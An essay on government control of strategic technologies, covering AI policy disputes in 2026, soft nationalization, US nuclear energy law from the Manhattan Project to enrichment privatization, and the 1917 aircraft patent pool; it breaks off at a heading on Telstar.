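# Government Control over Strategic Technologies and Private Developers' Say in Their Deployment

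## What government control of a technology means

A strategic technology is one that a government believes affects its military or economic power relative to other states. In the United States, nuclear reactors, aircraft, satellites and encryption have all met that description, and advanced AI models meet it now. The US government has owned some of these technologies outright, let firms sell others under licence, and left a few largely to the market. People have long argued over which course to take. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) holds that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central management or public ownership. The underlying question is who decides what happens with a technology once it matters to the state.

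Talk of "control" runs together four decisions that different parties can hold:

1. whether to build the technology at all;
2. whether to release it, and when;
3. who may have it;
4. what they may use it for.

The last three make up deployment. The developer's say is a private maker's influence over those three and over withdrawing the product later. For example, an aircraft company may choose to design a fighter on its own but still need its government's permission for every foreign sale.

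The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* similarly divides control of AI into custody, release authority, access and final decision rights, and warns that the word "nationalization" can hide the differences between them. Custody, meaning physical possession, belongs on the list because whoever has the machine or the model file can enforce decisions about the other three.

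### The instruments, from mildest to strongest

Governments move these decisions with eight main instruments. The table starts with the one that takes least from a developer.

| Instrument | What the government does | Decision it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase and funding | Pays for research, factories or finished goods | Whether to build |
| Voluntary agreement | Asks for access, tests or restraint, and the firm consents | Release, in part |
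| Licensing | Forbids an activity without a permit | Building or release, and use through the permit's conditions |
| Export control | Requires a permit before foreigners get the product | Who may have it |
| Secrecy order | Forbids an inventor to disclose an invention | Release, and so who may have it |
| Compelled production | Orders a firm to accept a contract and fill it first | What to build, and who gets it first |
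| Minority stake | Acquires part of the firm | None by itself; any of them if the shares carry a veto |
| Full ownership | Takes over the enterprise or founds its own | All four |

Government funding is the first form of control considered here because a firm can turn it down. In November 2026 the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital announced $925 million in conditional loan commitments to companies that develop battery materials, semiconductors, radar and drones (Setty, *DOD Inks $925M In Loans For US Defense Manufacturing*, 2026). Such loans change what firms build and how soon. The borrower still decides whom to sell to and which uses to allow, unless the loan terms restrict those decisions.

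Much American practice in this area rests on the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, which the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes title by title. Title III funds industrial capacity through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. Title VII provides for voluntary agreements with industry. These are the two mildest instruments on the list. Title I, which lets the president require firms to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work, is one of the harshest. Most of the DPA's powers were due to lapse on 30 September 2026, but President Trump invoked its financing provisions for oil production and refining on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

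The June 2026 executive order on AI is an example of a voluntary agreement. According to the Cairo Review, it rejects licensing and opens a 30-day channel through which developers can show the government a model before release. Legally, the developer still decides. How free that choice is depends on what happens to a firm that declines, and the signs are mixed at best. AI executives reportedly believe the government now expects early access. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* cites a warning from Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force, that the administration will probably put export controls on a company that does not "cooperate". An agreement that a firm signs under that warning is closer to a licence than the word "voluntary" suggests.

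A licence makes government approval a condition of going ahead. American companies have needed a federal licence to run commercial reactors since the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 first allowed them to do so. How much control a licence gives the government depends on the stage at which it applies. A developer that needs a permit only to sell a technology can still build it and use it in-house. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposed broader control in November 2026. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile post on a partisan blog, his plan would let the government use a defined administrative process to block a new model's internal training and internal use, as well as its commercial release, if it found the risk unacceptable.

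Export controls require a government licence before goods, software or technical knowledge reach foreign countries or foreign nationals. In principle, they do not restrict the home market, but a firm that cannot tell which users of its online service are foreign nationals may have to block everyone. The Trump administration used export controls against a leading AI developer in 2026, with little or no justification according to the Cato Institute.

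The government can restrict an invention before it is sold by issuing a secrecy order. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, it can withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to reveal the invention until it withdraws the order (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). The power extends to private inventions that the government neither owns nor controls, which the Federation of American Scientists called remarkable. In fiscal year 2017, the government issued 132 new orders, 39 of them to private inventors in whose work it had no property interest, and 5,784 orders were in effect at the end of the year (Federation of American Scientists, 2017). IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) gives a lower figure of about 50 of the 600,000 applications filed each year. By either count, secrecy orders affect very few inventors, but they severely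 restrict those inventors, who can neither publish the work nor show it to a buyer.

A government can also compel a firm to produce. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the first Trump administration invoked the Defense Production Act to have General Motors make ventilators (Attack of the Fanboy, *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*). The president must first find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its defence needs in any other way without seriously disrupting the civilian market. A bill that a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026 would also require a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. Presidents declare national emergencies themselves, so the added requirement might not be very hard to meet.

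The threat of an order can matter as much as the order itself. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, in a dispute covered by Grantham-Philips in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia* relays a Washington Post account that, in November of that year, senior defence officials discussed using the Act to press the board of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive. The Act gives the president no explicit power to appoint a company's head, but one official told the Post that it could force Nvidia to shift production towards military projects, which would reduce its profits. A Pentagon official denied that the conversations took place, as Attack of the Fanboy also notes.

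The government gains a claim on the firm itself when it takes a minority stake, as it has in the chipmaker Intel, but the other shareholders can still outvote it. A golden share, by contrast, carries a veto over major decisions. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes proposals for golden shares in AI companies that a government could use when public safety is under threat.

Kim's main subject is a case of full government ownership. During the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson started building a hydroelectric dam and factories at Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River, to make an ingredient of explosives. In 1921 Henry Ford offered to buy the factories and lease the dam. Congress refused, and a public body, the Tennessee Valley Authority, later extended state control over the region's power. No private developer was left to have a say in how the technology was used.

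The ranking is approximate. A silent minority government stake restricts a developer less than a secrecy order does, and a licence with strict enough conditions can leave a private owner with very little to decide.

### What gives a developer leverage

A government can seize a factory more easily than it can seize what the staff know. The Cairo Review argues that even in China, where the state has far more power to compel than Washington has, a lab that lost its best researchers in a takeover could fall behind despite privileged access to state computing. If the Post's sources are right, the Nvidia episode also shows this dependence on individuals, since officials considered a wartime production law in the belief that national security required one particular private executive.

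Developers can also refuse a contract, or accept it only with use restrictions, which forbid certain uses. Anthropic agreed to work with the US government under two such restrictions, one on mass domestic surveillance of Americans and the other on fully autonomous weapons. A refusal hurts the government most when no other supplier can meet its needs, but that is also when officials have the most reason to compel the developer. The Cairo Review expects the state's position to harden once a model becomes indispensable. If other suppliers are available, a developer that refuses usually only loses the business.

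How much technical control a company keeps after a sale depends on the product. The maker of a machine loses most control over it at delivery, whereas a company that runs a service on its own computers can change it, watch how customers use it, or switch it off. The developer of an open-weight AI model deliberately gives up this control by publishing the trained parameters so that others can run the model. Even a developer that keeps its model private may share control with the company that hosts it. In 2026, Amazon's cloud business reportedly alerted US officials to a possible way around the safeguards of an Anthropic model, and the Cairo Review suggests that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators" of AI.

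Developers can also challenge government control in court. Heffernan mentions in *The State of the AI Market in Wartime* (2026) that Anthropic is contesting a supply chain risk designation, which bars a supplier's products from specified federal contracts on security grounds. The Cato Institute argues that the First Amendment protects much of what people do when they develop and use AI, which would give firms a constitutional claim as well. But litigation is slow, and it helps most where a statute sets conditions that a judge can check, as Title I of the DPA does. A judge has less to check when officials impose heavy sanctions without a specific statute or published reasons, as Cato complains they can under AI policy in 2026.

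Foreign customers give developers an argument against government control more than a means of resisting it. If the US government can delay or withdraw access to American models, buyers abroad may prefer Chinese open-weight models, which no US agency can switch off. A government that wants its firms to lead the world market has some reason to take that risk seriously.

Public opinion is a developer's least dependable asset. Ford's bid for Muscle Shoals failed despite great popular enthusiasm. Public opinion can also turn against developers. Kim expects louder calls for public intervention if AI companies abandon their own ethical commitments.

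### Why "the state or the market" is too coarse

Apple, a private company, owns the iPhone's design, but the phone depends on the Internet, satellite positioning and touchscreens, which Higdon's *The CEO and the Spy* traces to Cold War military spending. US export rules also govern where Apple may ship the phone because it contains strong encryption, and Apple needs a licence or an exemption to ship it to embargoed countries.

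Control of the iPhone is split between the state and the market, as the four decisions show. Public money helped create the underlying technologies. Apple decided to build the phone and when to sell it. The government rules out certain destinations, and owners choose most of what they do with the device, within the law and Apple's own rules. Early public funding alone gave the state little say over the finished product.

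The parties can also overlap more than this. In 2026, Anthropic owned the Claude models, government agencies used them in classified systems, and the government restricted access to one of them.

### Soft nationalization

Nationalization in the strict sense means transferring a private firm or its assets into state ownership. *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng, 2024), an article from the research group Convergence Analysis, uses the term "soft nationalization" more loosely, for the many policy levers with which a government can increase its control over the direction, impact and uses of a private industry without taking full ownership. The article sorts these levers into thirteen groups and orders each from less to more intrusive. Government oversight, for example, begins with monitoring and reporting and ends with permanent officials inside the lab. Shareholding begins with a stake of perhaps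 10 to 25% and ends with a complete buyout. The article predicted, but did not recommend, that the US government would use these levers one after another as its security worries grew.

Convergence Analysis was arguing against a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. His *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicted that the US government would gather all work on frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, into a single state project like the wartime Manhattan Project. Convergence Analysis thought this unlikely, partly because policymakers would fear losing the American lead, since a single project would end the competition and variety of approaches that had produced it. The companies' size was another obstacle. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, with their AI labs tightly bound into the rest of the business, and Nvidia,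 which many takeover scenarios would have to include, was worth $3 trillion. (Prices have not come down since. Hot Air puts Anthropic alone at about $1.5 trillion when it listed in late 2026.) Finally, the state could get what it wanted more cheaply than by buying out shareholders. For example, it could keep a model out of Chinese hands by restricting the developer's customers and imposing security standards.

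The argument from size is the weakest of these. A reader objected in a comment that the article treats AI as a normal technology, and that a government sufficiently alarmed about superintelligence would get around the legal and financial obstacles. Convergence Analysis replied that ownership and control are different. It argued that the US government mainly wants a say over cyber operations, weapons and China's access, and that ownership would add little to that. It added that political systems move slowly, so officials would try lesser measures first, probably over several years. This is a fair answer as long as those measures work. The article itself treats full takeover as a last resort, and in one of its hypothetical scenarios the government buys out a biotech startup whose AI makes lethal viruses easy to design.

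Events up to 2026 fit the prediction fairly well. The Cairo Review judged that formal nationalization in the United States was some way off but that soft nationalization was "already underway". It dates the start to a 2023 executive order that used DPA authority to make developers of powerful models report their safety tests and large computing clusters. Reporting does not transfer any of the four decisions to the government, but officials need information about a model to judge whether it is fit for release. In the Review's sequence, conditions on access and release come next, followed by the absorption of the labs' work into defence and intelligence.

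The two accounts differ on how deliberate the process is. Convergence Analysis imagined a government choosing among policy tools to suit its security needs. The Cairo Review's account of the 2026 dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 model describes cloud providers, developers, intelligence agencies and White House officials apparently improvising a decision, with no settled rule on which of them had the authority to make it.

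## Nuclear energy: a state monopoly opened to licensed firms

The United States settled authority over nuclear energy by statute. Within a year of the bombing of Hiroshima, Congress had decided who could own the material, run the plants and know the science, and in almost every case it chose the federal government. Over the next half century, it passed parts of the business to private firms. Private companies had been involved even before the statute, because the Army could not make a bomb without them. Writers on AI often look to this history for lessons, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do.

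### DuPont works for a dollar

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, needed plutonium on an industrial scale. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the Army, wanted the chemical company DuPont to produce it. The Department of Energy's *DuPont Company* describes how he tried to recruit the firm in the autumn of 1942, telling its executives that no other company could do the job and that the outcome of the war might depend on their answer. They hesitated because the physics was far outside their experience and engineers they sent to the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago (the "Met Lab") found no assurance that the process would work. Even on favourable assumptions, they thought the odds of regular production by 1945 were poor.

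Their caution was reasonable, because DuPont would have to design a full-scale plant based on an experimental reactor that ran at 0.2 kilowatts and chemical tests on half a milligram of plutonium. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's account of the project, says that no sane engineer would have attempted such a jump in a single stage in peacetime.

DuPont accepted in December 1942. Under the contract, the government reimbursed all of the company's costs and paid a fixed fee of one dollar. DuPont had to return any overhead allowance it did not spend, and it kept no patent rights. In exchange, the government covered the company against losses.

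The company had insisted on taking no profit and no patents because critics had called it a "merchant of death" after the First World War, and its managers did not want to hear that again. It also asked for the protection against losses, since nobody could predict the hazards. The condition on patents became general practice. The Manhattan District's *General Patents*, the project's internal history, records that a presidential directive led officials to put a clause assigning patent rights into all later contracts and to renegotiate the existing ones.

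DuPont demanded and got complete control of the engineering, which left the Met Lab's physicists in a subordinate role. Its engineers studied the helium-cooled reactor that the laboratory had first preferred and rejected it in favor of a water-cooled design, which one group of the laboratory's physicists had also been developing.

This control did not extend beyond the factories. DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, met the Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb's use and on postwar policy, on 1 June 1945. Executives from Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and Union Carbide joined him, according to the online history *The Manhattan Project*. The committee mainly wanted their estimate of how long the Soviet Union would need to build similar plants. It treated them as experts on industry, and the decision about using the bomb against Japan did not depend on their consent.

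DuPont's strongest bargaining advantage was its ability to leave. A few weeks after Japan surrendered, it asked Groves to find another operator for its plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington state. The Secretary of War pleaded with Carpenter to stay, but he politely declined. In 1950 the government asked DuPont to build new reactors at Savannah River, South Carolina, to make material for the hydrogen bomb. Crawford Greenewalt, by then DuPont's president, wanted full responsibility for design, construction and initial operation, and a letter from President Truman confirming that the project was vital to national security. DuPont again worked at cost plus a dollar. TIME's *How to Make a Buck* reported that the government had only just paid the dollar it owed under the wartime contract, because that contract had taken so long to close. The company stayed at Savannah River until 1989.

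So DuPont could refuse the work, choose how to do it and leave afterwards. It had no say over who received the plutonium or what they did with it, and it does not seem to have wanted a say.

### What the scientists asked for

Some of the project's scientists wanted a say in the bomb's use. Seven of them at the Met Lab, led by the physicist James Franck, completed *The Franck Report* on 11 June 1945 (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They claimed no authority on national policy, but felt a duty to speak because they knew of a danger that almost nobody else did.

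The Franck Report argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, since the basic physics was common knowledge, and that the country could not gain control of the world's uranium. American industry could build more bombs than anyone else's, but a larger stockpile would not prevent a surprise attack on the country's crowded cities. Safety therefore depended on an international agreement, and other nations would be unlikely to trust a government that had secretly built such a weapon and then dropped it without warning. The report proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

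For readers who thought agreement was hopeless, they added that if an arms race was coming anyway, the United States should delay the first demonstration to lengthen its lead. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start. This was about right, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

The report had no visible effect. Franck took it to Washington, where an aide told him, falsely, that Secretary of War Henry Stimson was out of town. Arthur Compton, the Met Lab's director, attached a note objecting that the report ignored the lives that using the bomb might save. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) says it is uncertain whether Stimson saw the report. The Interim Committee had already concluded on 1 June that the United States should use the bomb against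 Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi advised the committee through an official channel, its scientific panel, which reported on 16 June. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote that their fellow scientists were divided, but that they themselves could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that scientists had "no proprietary rights" in such questions and no special competence to solve them.

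The panel's main advice matched what the committee had already decided, so the outcome does not show that the panel had more influence than Franck. The panel also recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it, and asking how they might cooperate. The government did not do this. At the Potsdam conference in July, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force.

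The last attempt was a petition to the president dated 17 July, which the physicist Leo Szilard wrote and 69 colleagues signed. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) accepted that the decision belonged to Truman as commander-in-chief, but asked him not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, Szilard asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

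Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels, which meant through him. He held it until August, and Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret, so neither Stimson nor Truman read it before Hiroshima. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) says that the Army halted the petition at the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee, saying it implied that a usable bomb existed. Few signers worked on weapons after the war, because many could not get a security clearance and others still objected to the work.

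The scientists who built the atomic bomb had no contract to refuse and no customers, and they could not legally tell the public what they knew. The limits on what they could say publicly loosened when the war ended.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

In October 1945, the Truman administration backed the May–Johnson bill, which would have created a powerful commission with a strong military presence. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence found the bill acceptable, but many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge objected because it would keep research under military control in peacetime and threatened up to ten years in prison for security violations (*The Manhattan Project*). They lobbied Congress and went to the press. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that some regarded the "nationalization of atomic research" as a fatal error and talked of breaking Army security rules to force a showdown.

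Truman withdrew his support, and Senator Brien McMahon then introduced a substitute that put civilians in charge. Truman signed the amended version on 1 August 1946. The scientists won civilian control, but the government's restrictions were no looser. Mazuzan and Walker (1984), in *Controlling the Atom*, a history of early nuclear regulation, note the irony that some of the most conservative members of Congress, lifelong opponents of big government, championed the monopoly. The bomb had been a military project from the start, and the growing conflict with the Soviet Union made legislators determined to keep it exclusively American.

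In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the U.S. Congress gave the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ownership of all fissionable material in the country, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, including any produced later. Private holders received compensation. The AEC could let laboratories and hospitals keep and use some of the material, but not own it. Miners could still own uranium ore, but they needed a licence to transfer it once it was out of the ground.

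The AEC also became the sole owner of plants that produced fissionable material, except research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb. Companies could run the government's plants under contract, much as DuPont had done.

Civil uses required a licence. Before licensing a use, the AEC had to report on it to Congress and wait 90 days, and it could revoke a licence at any time. It could not license a private activity that produced fissionable material as a by-product. This clause shut electricity companies out of nuclear power almost completely, because an ordinary uranium reactor turns part of its fuel into plutonium as it runs. A power station with such a reactor would also have been a plutonium plant, which only the AEC could own.

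Congress created a category of information called "restricted data". It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material and using that material to generate power, except what the AEC chose to release. An idea that fell within the definition was secret from the moment someone had it, even if no official had classified it, which is why lawyers call such information "born secret". Anyone who disclosed restricted data with intent to injure the United States faced up to 20 years in prison or, if the jury recommended it, life imprisonment or death. The May–Johnson bill's ten-year prison term, which had so alarmed the scientists, remained as the maximum for a lesser offence.

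The patent rules also distinguished military from civil work. Congress abolished patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for producing fissionable material, and paid compensation for those it revoked. Inventors had to report such discoveries to the AEC, generally within 60 days. They could still patent civil uses, but the AEC could declare a patent "affected with the public interest" and open it to every licensee for a reasonable royalty. No court could then stop a licensee from using the invention.

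Five full-time civilians ran the AEC. Truman chose David Lilienthal, who already headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, as chairman. A committee of officers could object to the AEC's decisions on military matters, and the president settled any dispute that the service secretaries took up. He also had to approve the production of weapons at least once a year. Civilians had custody of the weapons at first, but from the Eisenhower administration onward the armed forces held nearly all of them and could use none without presidential authority, according to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, on a website about presidents and nuclear weapons.

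### How far the secrecy rule reached

Congress kept the category of restricted data when it relaxed other parts of the law in 1954. A magazine tested the category 25 years later.

In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin, prepared to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland, who had never held a security clearance, had pieced the design together from open literature, interviews and tours of weapons plants. The magazine sent the draft to the Department of Energy for checking. The government asked for cuts and sued when the editors refused, arguing that the article contained restricted data and that Morland's sources made no difference.

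In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction against publication in March 1979. The Supreme Court had refused in 1971 to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, but Warren found two differences between the cases. The Pentagon Papers were historical, whereas a bomb design might help another country to arm itself, and this time a statute expressly allowed the government to seek an injunction. Although he did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, he reasoned that a mistaken ruling for the magazine could be irreversible, while a mistaken ruling against it would only curtail its freedom to publish.

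The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court ruled, a small newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue.

No higher court has decided whether the government can own a secret that a private citizen worked out alone. Warren's ruling shows that a trial judge will enforce the rule when the subject is the hydrogen bomb, but enforcement did little once the information was in print. The rule has constrained companies more effectively. In 2001, the Department of Energy classified parts of SILEX, a laser process for enriching uranium that an Australian firm had developed privately. A company that needs a US licence and US customers can hardly publish such information and contest its classification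 afterwards.

### Letting firms in, 1954 to 1964

By 1953, the reasons for the monopoly had weakened. The Soviet Union had its own bomb, so secrecy protected less, and Britain was building a reactor to supply its grid. In December, President Eisenhower proposed his Atoms for Peace programme to the United Nations. The encyclopedia article *Atomic Energy Acts* explains that he wanted to share materials and know-how with friendly countries and have the AEC encourage American industry to develop nuclear power. The 1946 Act had described the effects of civil atomic energy as impossible to determine. Its replacement, which became law on 30 August 1954, treated peaceful use as an established possibility and a goal of national policy.

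The 1954 Act let private companies own and operate reactors for the first time. They needed a construction permit to build a reactor and an operating licence to run it, and the AEC could later modify or revoke the licence. Patent law became more generous to civil inventors. The AEC also let companies with cleared staff see restricted data, and by 1955 it had declassified most of its reactor literature. The government still controlled exports, and American companies could sell reactors only to countries that had signed a cooperation agreement with the United States.

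The government still owned the fuel, and companies leased it. The AEC now had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. These jobs conflicted, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History* describes how hard it was for the AEC to protect the public without holding back a young industry. Congress separated the two jobs in the 1970s by abolishing the AEC and giving safety regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

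Private companies were slow to invest even after they were permitted to. The first full-scale American power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, was a government project that had begun as a reactor for an aircraft carrier. During the budget cuts of 1953, officials dropped the naval requirements, which saved $60 million, and turned it into a civil demonstration, according to a history by the nuclear engineer Touran (2019). The AEC owned the reactor, and a Pittsburgh utility supplied the site and the generating equipment and ran the plant. For other projects, the AEC offered free research in its laboratories and waived the charge for fuel for several years. Some Democrats thought even this was too slow, and in 1956 they proposed a bill for the government to build large demonstration plants itself. The bill passed the Senate but failed in the House.

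Insurance was a harder problem because no group of insurers would cover the damage that a severe reactor accident might do, and manufacturers feared ruinous lawsuits. Congress responded with the Price–Anderson Act of 1957. It required reactor owners to buy the private insurance available, at first $60 million, and the government promised up to $500 million more. The act capped total liability at $560 million, according to EBSCO's *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability*.

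DuPont had asked for similar protection in 1942. The wartime government took on a contractor's losses for a weapon it had ordered, whereas under Price–Anderson it took on much of the risk of plants that companies chose to build for profit. Victims had no claim on anyone for damage above the cap. The same year the act passed, the AEC published a study estimating that a worst-case accident, which it considered very unlikely, could cause up to $7 billion in property damage, more than twelve times the cap.

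Government ownership of fuel was the last part of the civil monopoly to end. A 1964 law let companies own enriched uranium and plutonium, and required them to own their reactor fuel by mid-1973. It also authorized the AEC to enrich customers' uranium for a fee from 1969, in plants the government continued to own.

By then, utilities decided whether to build reactors but needed the AEC's permission to operate them. Foreign sales also required government approval, and the state kept control of military use.

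### Did the monopoly delay civil power?

Supporters of private enterprise have a simple case that the state monopoly held back civilian nuclear power. For eight years, the law prevented utilities from owning ordinary power reactors. Only the AEC could build them, and Mazuzan and Walker confirm that it postponed major civil projects until the weapons programme was on a sound footing. Secrecy also kept companies from seeing the data they needed to judge whether nuclear power was a good business.

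One counterargument is that companies would not have built much even without the state monopoly. When Congress opened the field in 1954, companies wanted free research, cheap fuel and a limit on their liability. American coal was cheap, and no one knew what a reactor would cost to run. The water-cooled designs that came to dominate the industry drew heavily on the Navy's submarine programme, which no utility would have paid for.

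This reply is persuasive but somewhat overstated. Utilities in Chicago and New York obtained construction permits for large reactors in 1956, the year before Price–Anderson, although they probably expected Congress to act on liability before the reactors started up. The monopoly also caused some of the companies' timidity, because boards that had been unable to see the technical data until the mid-1950s had good reason to be nervous.

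The Soviet Union connected a small reactor to its grid in 1954, and in 1956 Britain opened a much larger station at Calder Hall, which also made plutonium for British weapons. Both programmes belonged entirely to the state, and both delivered power before Shippingport did at the end of 1957. The AEC's priorities therefore explain more of the American delay than state ownership by itself. The monopoly still mattered, because the law allowed nobody else to develop nuclear power while the AEC was occupied with weapons.

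The exact length of the delay is unclear, but it was at most eight years, and the slow start after 1954 suggests it was much shorter. Congress introduced the liability cap as temporary help for a new industry, but the cap has lasted longer than the monopoly did. In 2024, Congress extended it to 2065.

### The government sells enrichment and returns

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that fissions readily. A plant that makes reactor fuel can in principle make material for bombs, which is one reason the government kept control of this stage longest. In 1992, Congress created a government corporation, the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), to run the plants as a business. The government sold it to private investors in July 1998 and raised about $1.9 billion.

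USEC was also the government's agent for buying uranium from dismantled Russian warheads, which it resold as reactor fuel. The economist Joseph Stiglitz, who had chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, opposed privatising USEC. He argued that the United States wanted to secure as much Russian material as possible, whereas a private USEC would profit from keeping cheap imports off its market. The Russian programme was completed in 2013, but for 15 years this disarmament policy depended on a company whose shareholders had other interests.

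USEC failed as a business. It had inherited early Cold War plants that consumed enormous amounts of electricity, while its European competitors used far more efficient centrifuges. It closed its last plant, in Paducah, Kentucky, in 2013, filed for bankruptcy in March 2014, and emerged that September as Centrus Energy.

The United States was left with one commercial enrichment plant, in New Mexico, owned by the European company Urenco. International agreements limit Urenco's technology to peaceful purposes. The US government, which once owned all the enriched uranium in the country, has read these agreements as barring it from using the plant's uranium to fuel the reactors that make tritium for its warheads.

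Russia's invasion of Ukraine made the gap urgent because American utilities bought roughly a quarter of their enriched uranium from Russia. Congress banned those imports in 2024, with waivers until 2028, and released $2.7 billion to rebuild domestic supply. In January 2026, the Department of Energy divided nearly all of the money equally among a Centrus subsidiary, a start-up called General Matter and the American arm of Orano, which the French state controls. Each can earn up to $900 million for enriched uranium as it meets its milestones. The government is again a financier and customer, but the companies will own their plants, unlike in 1946, when the government held title to everything.

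The US government has negotiated a possible ownership stake in the reactor builder Westinghouse. Under an October 2025 agreement with the company's owners, the government is to arrange financing for at least $80 billion of new plants. If it commits to the plants, it becomes entitled to 20% of Westinghouse's cash distributions above $17.5 billion, and it may be able to require a stock-market listing that would turn this claim into shares. The government could already block Westinghouse's foreign sales through export approvals, so the agreement mainly adds a claim on the profits.

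## Aircraft and satellites: private builders under government contracts and licences

Private firms designed and built most US aircraft and satellites, and the government never took ownership of them all, as it had with enriched uranium. But it was usually the largest customer, it granted the operating licences and export permits, and for the first decades of spaceflight it controlled the rockets.

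### The aircraft patent pool of 1917

The government's first major intervention in the industry was over a patent. Orville and Wilbur Wright had patented a method of balancing an aeroplane by twisting its wings in opposite directions. Their rival Glenn Curtiss used hinged flaps, and the Wrights sued him in 1909, claiming that their patent covered flaps too. Orville won in 1914, two years after Wilbur's death. Curtiss then made a small change to his controls, which forced the Wright company to sue again (Bittlingmayer, 1988, *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement*).

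Orville Wright sold the Wright Company in 1915. In December 1916 its successor, Wright-Martin, demanded 5% of the price of every aircraft that other manufacturers sold, and at least $10,000 a year from each of them. Curtiss also wanted royalties on his patents. According to NASA's *Model Research* (2024), a history of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), lawsuits and threats of lawsuits had already frightened many manufacturers out of the business. The Army and Navy expected to need thousands of planes, so they asked NACA, the government's aviation research body, to find a solution.

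NACA had no authority over manufacturers, but it gained leverage when Charles Walcott, who chaired its executive committee, got Congress to set aside $1 million in a naval spending bill for the basic patents. The money could be used to buy the patents or to condemn them, which means taking them and paying compensation. NACA told the manufacturers it would prefer that they license their patents to one another, as carmakers already did. It could also offer the prospect of large orders. Wright-Martin and Curtiss agreed in June 1917 and immediately received contracts worth millions of dollars, according to *The Patent Pool*, part of an online history of the Wrights.

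Each member of the pool let all the others use its aircraft patents and paid $200 for every plane it built. Wright-Martin received $135 of this, Curtiss $40, and the association that ran the pool $25. Payments to each company would end when they reached $2 million or when its patent expired. A new invention earned royalties only if arbitrators considered it a significant advance. Members brought 159 patents to arbitration between 1929 and 1935, and the arbitrators refused payment for 87 of them.

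The government could also give one company's design to another company to build. The designer then received 1% of the purchase price, up to $50,000 per model. Designers lost more control through this practice than through the low royalties, because they could no longer decide who made their aircraft.

Historians disagree about whether the government needed to step in. Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, argue that patents were not blocking production and that officials invented the crisis to get the patents cheaply. Their summary, *How the US government invented and exploited the “patent troll” hold-up myth* (Oxford University Press, 2014), points out that the Wrights never stopped Curtiss from making planes. They put the pool's royalty on the Wright patent at about 1%, while Congress considered 5% fair for a patent that belonged to a wartime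 enemy. *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers’ Patent* (Patent Progress, 2015) disputes one of their main claims and defends the traditional account.

Curtiss's sales and orders support the sceptics. He reported sales of $6 million in 1915, the year after he lost in court, and had $11 million in orders by October 1916. Against the sceptics, the Army received only 64 of the 366 planes it ordered in 1916, although inexperienced manufacturers might have missed that target without any patent dispute. The pool did not ruin Wright-Martin. The company collected its full $2 million, and by the highest estimate it had paid a little over $1 million for the patent. Still, it settled for much less than it had demanded, which Bittlingmayer attributes to the threat of government action.

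Some critics thought the government had been too generous to the companies. The Aeronautical Society of America complained to President Wilson of an "aircraft trust" that would squeeze out small firms. The Justice Department declared the agreement legal in October 1917, but the government halved the royalties the following year. According to NASA's history, the pool did favour large, established companies over small inventors.

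The industry still depended on government orders after the patent dispute ended. Within days of the armistice in 1918, the government cancelled $100 million in contracts, and production fell from 14,000 aircraft that year to 263 in 1922. The patent pool survived until 1975, when the Justice Department, which had approved it in 1917, got it dissolved, arguing that it reduced competition in innovation.

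### AT&T builds Telstar

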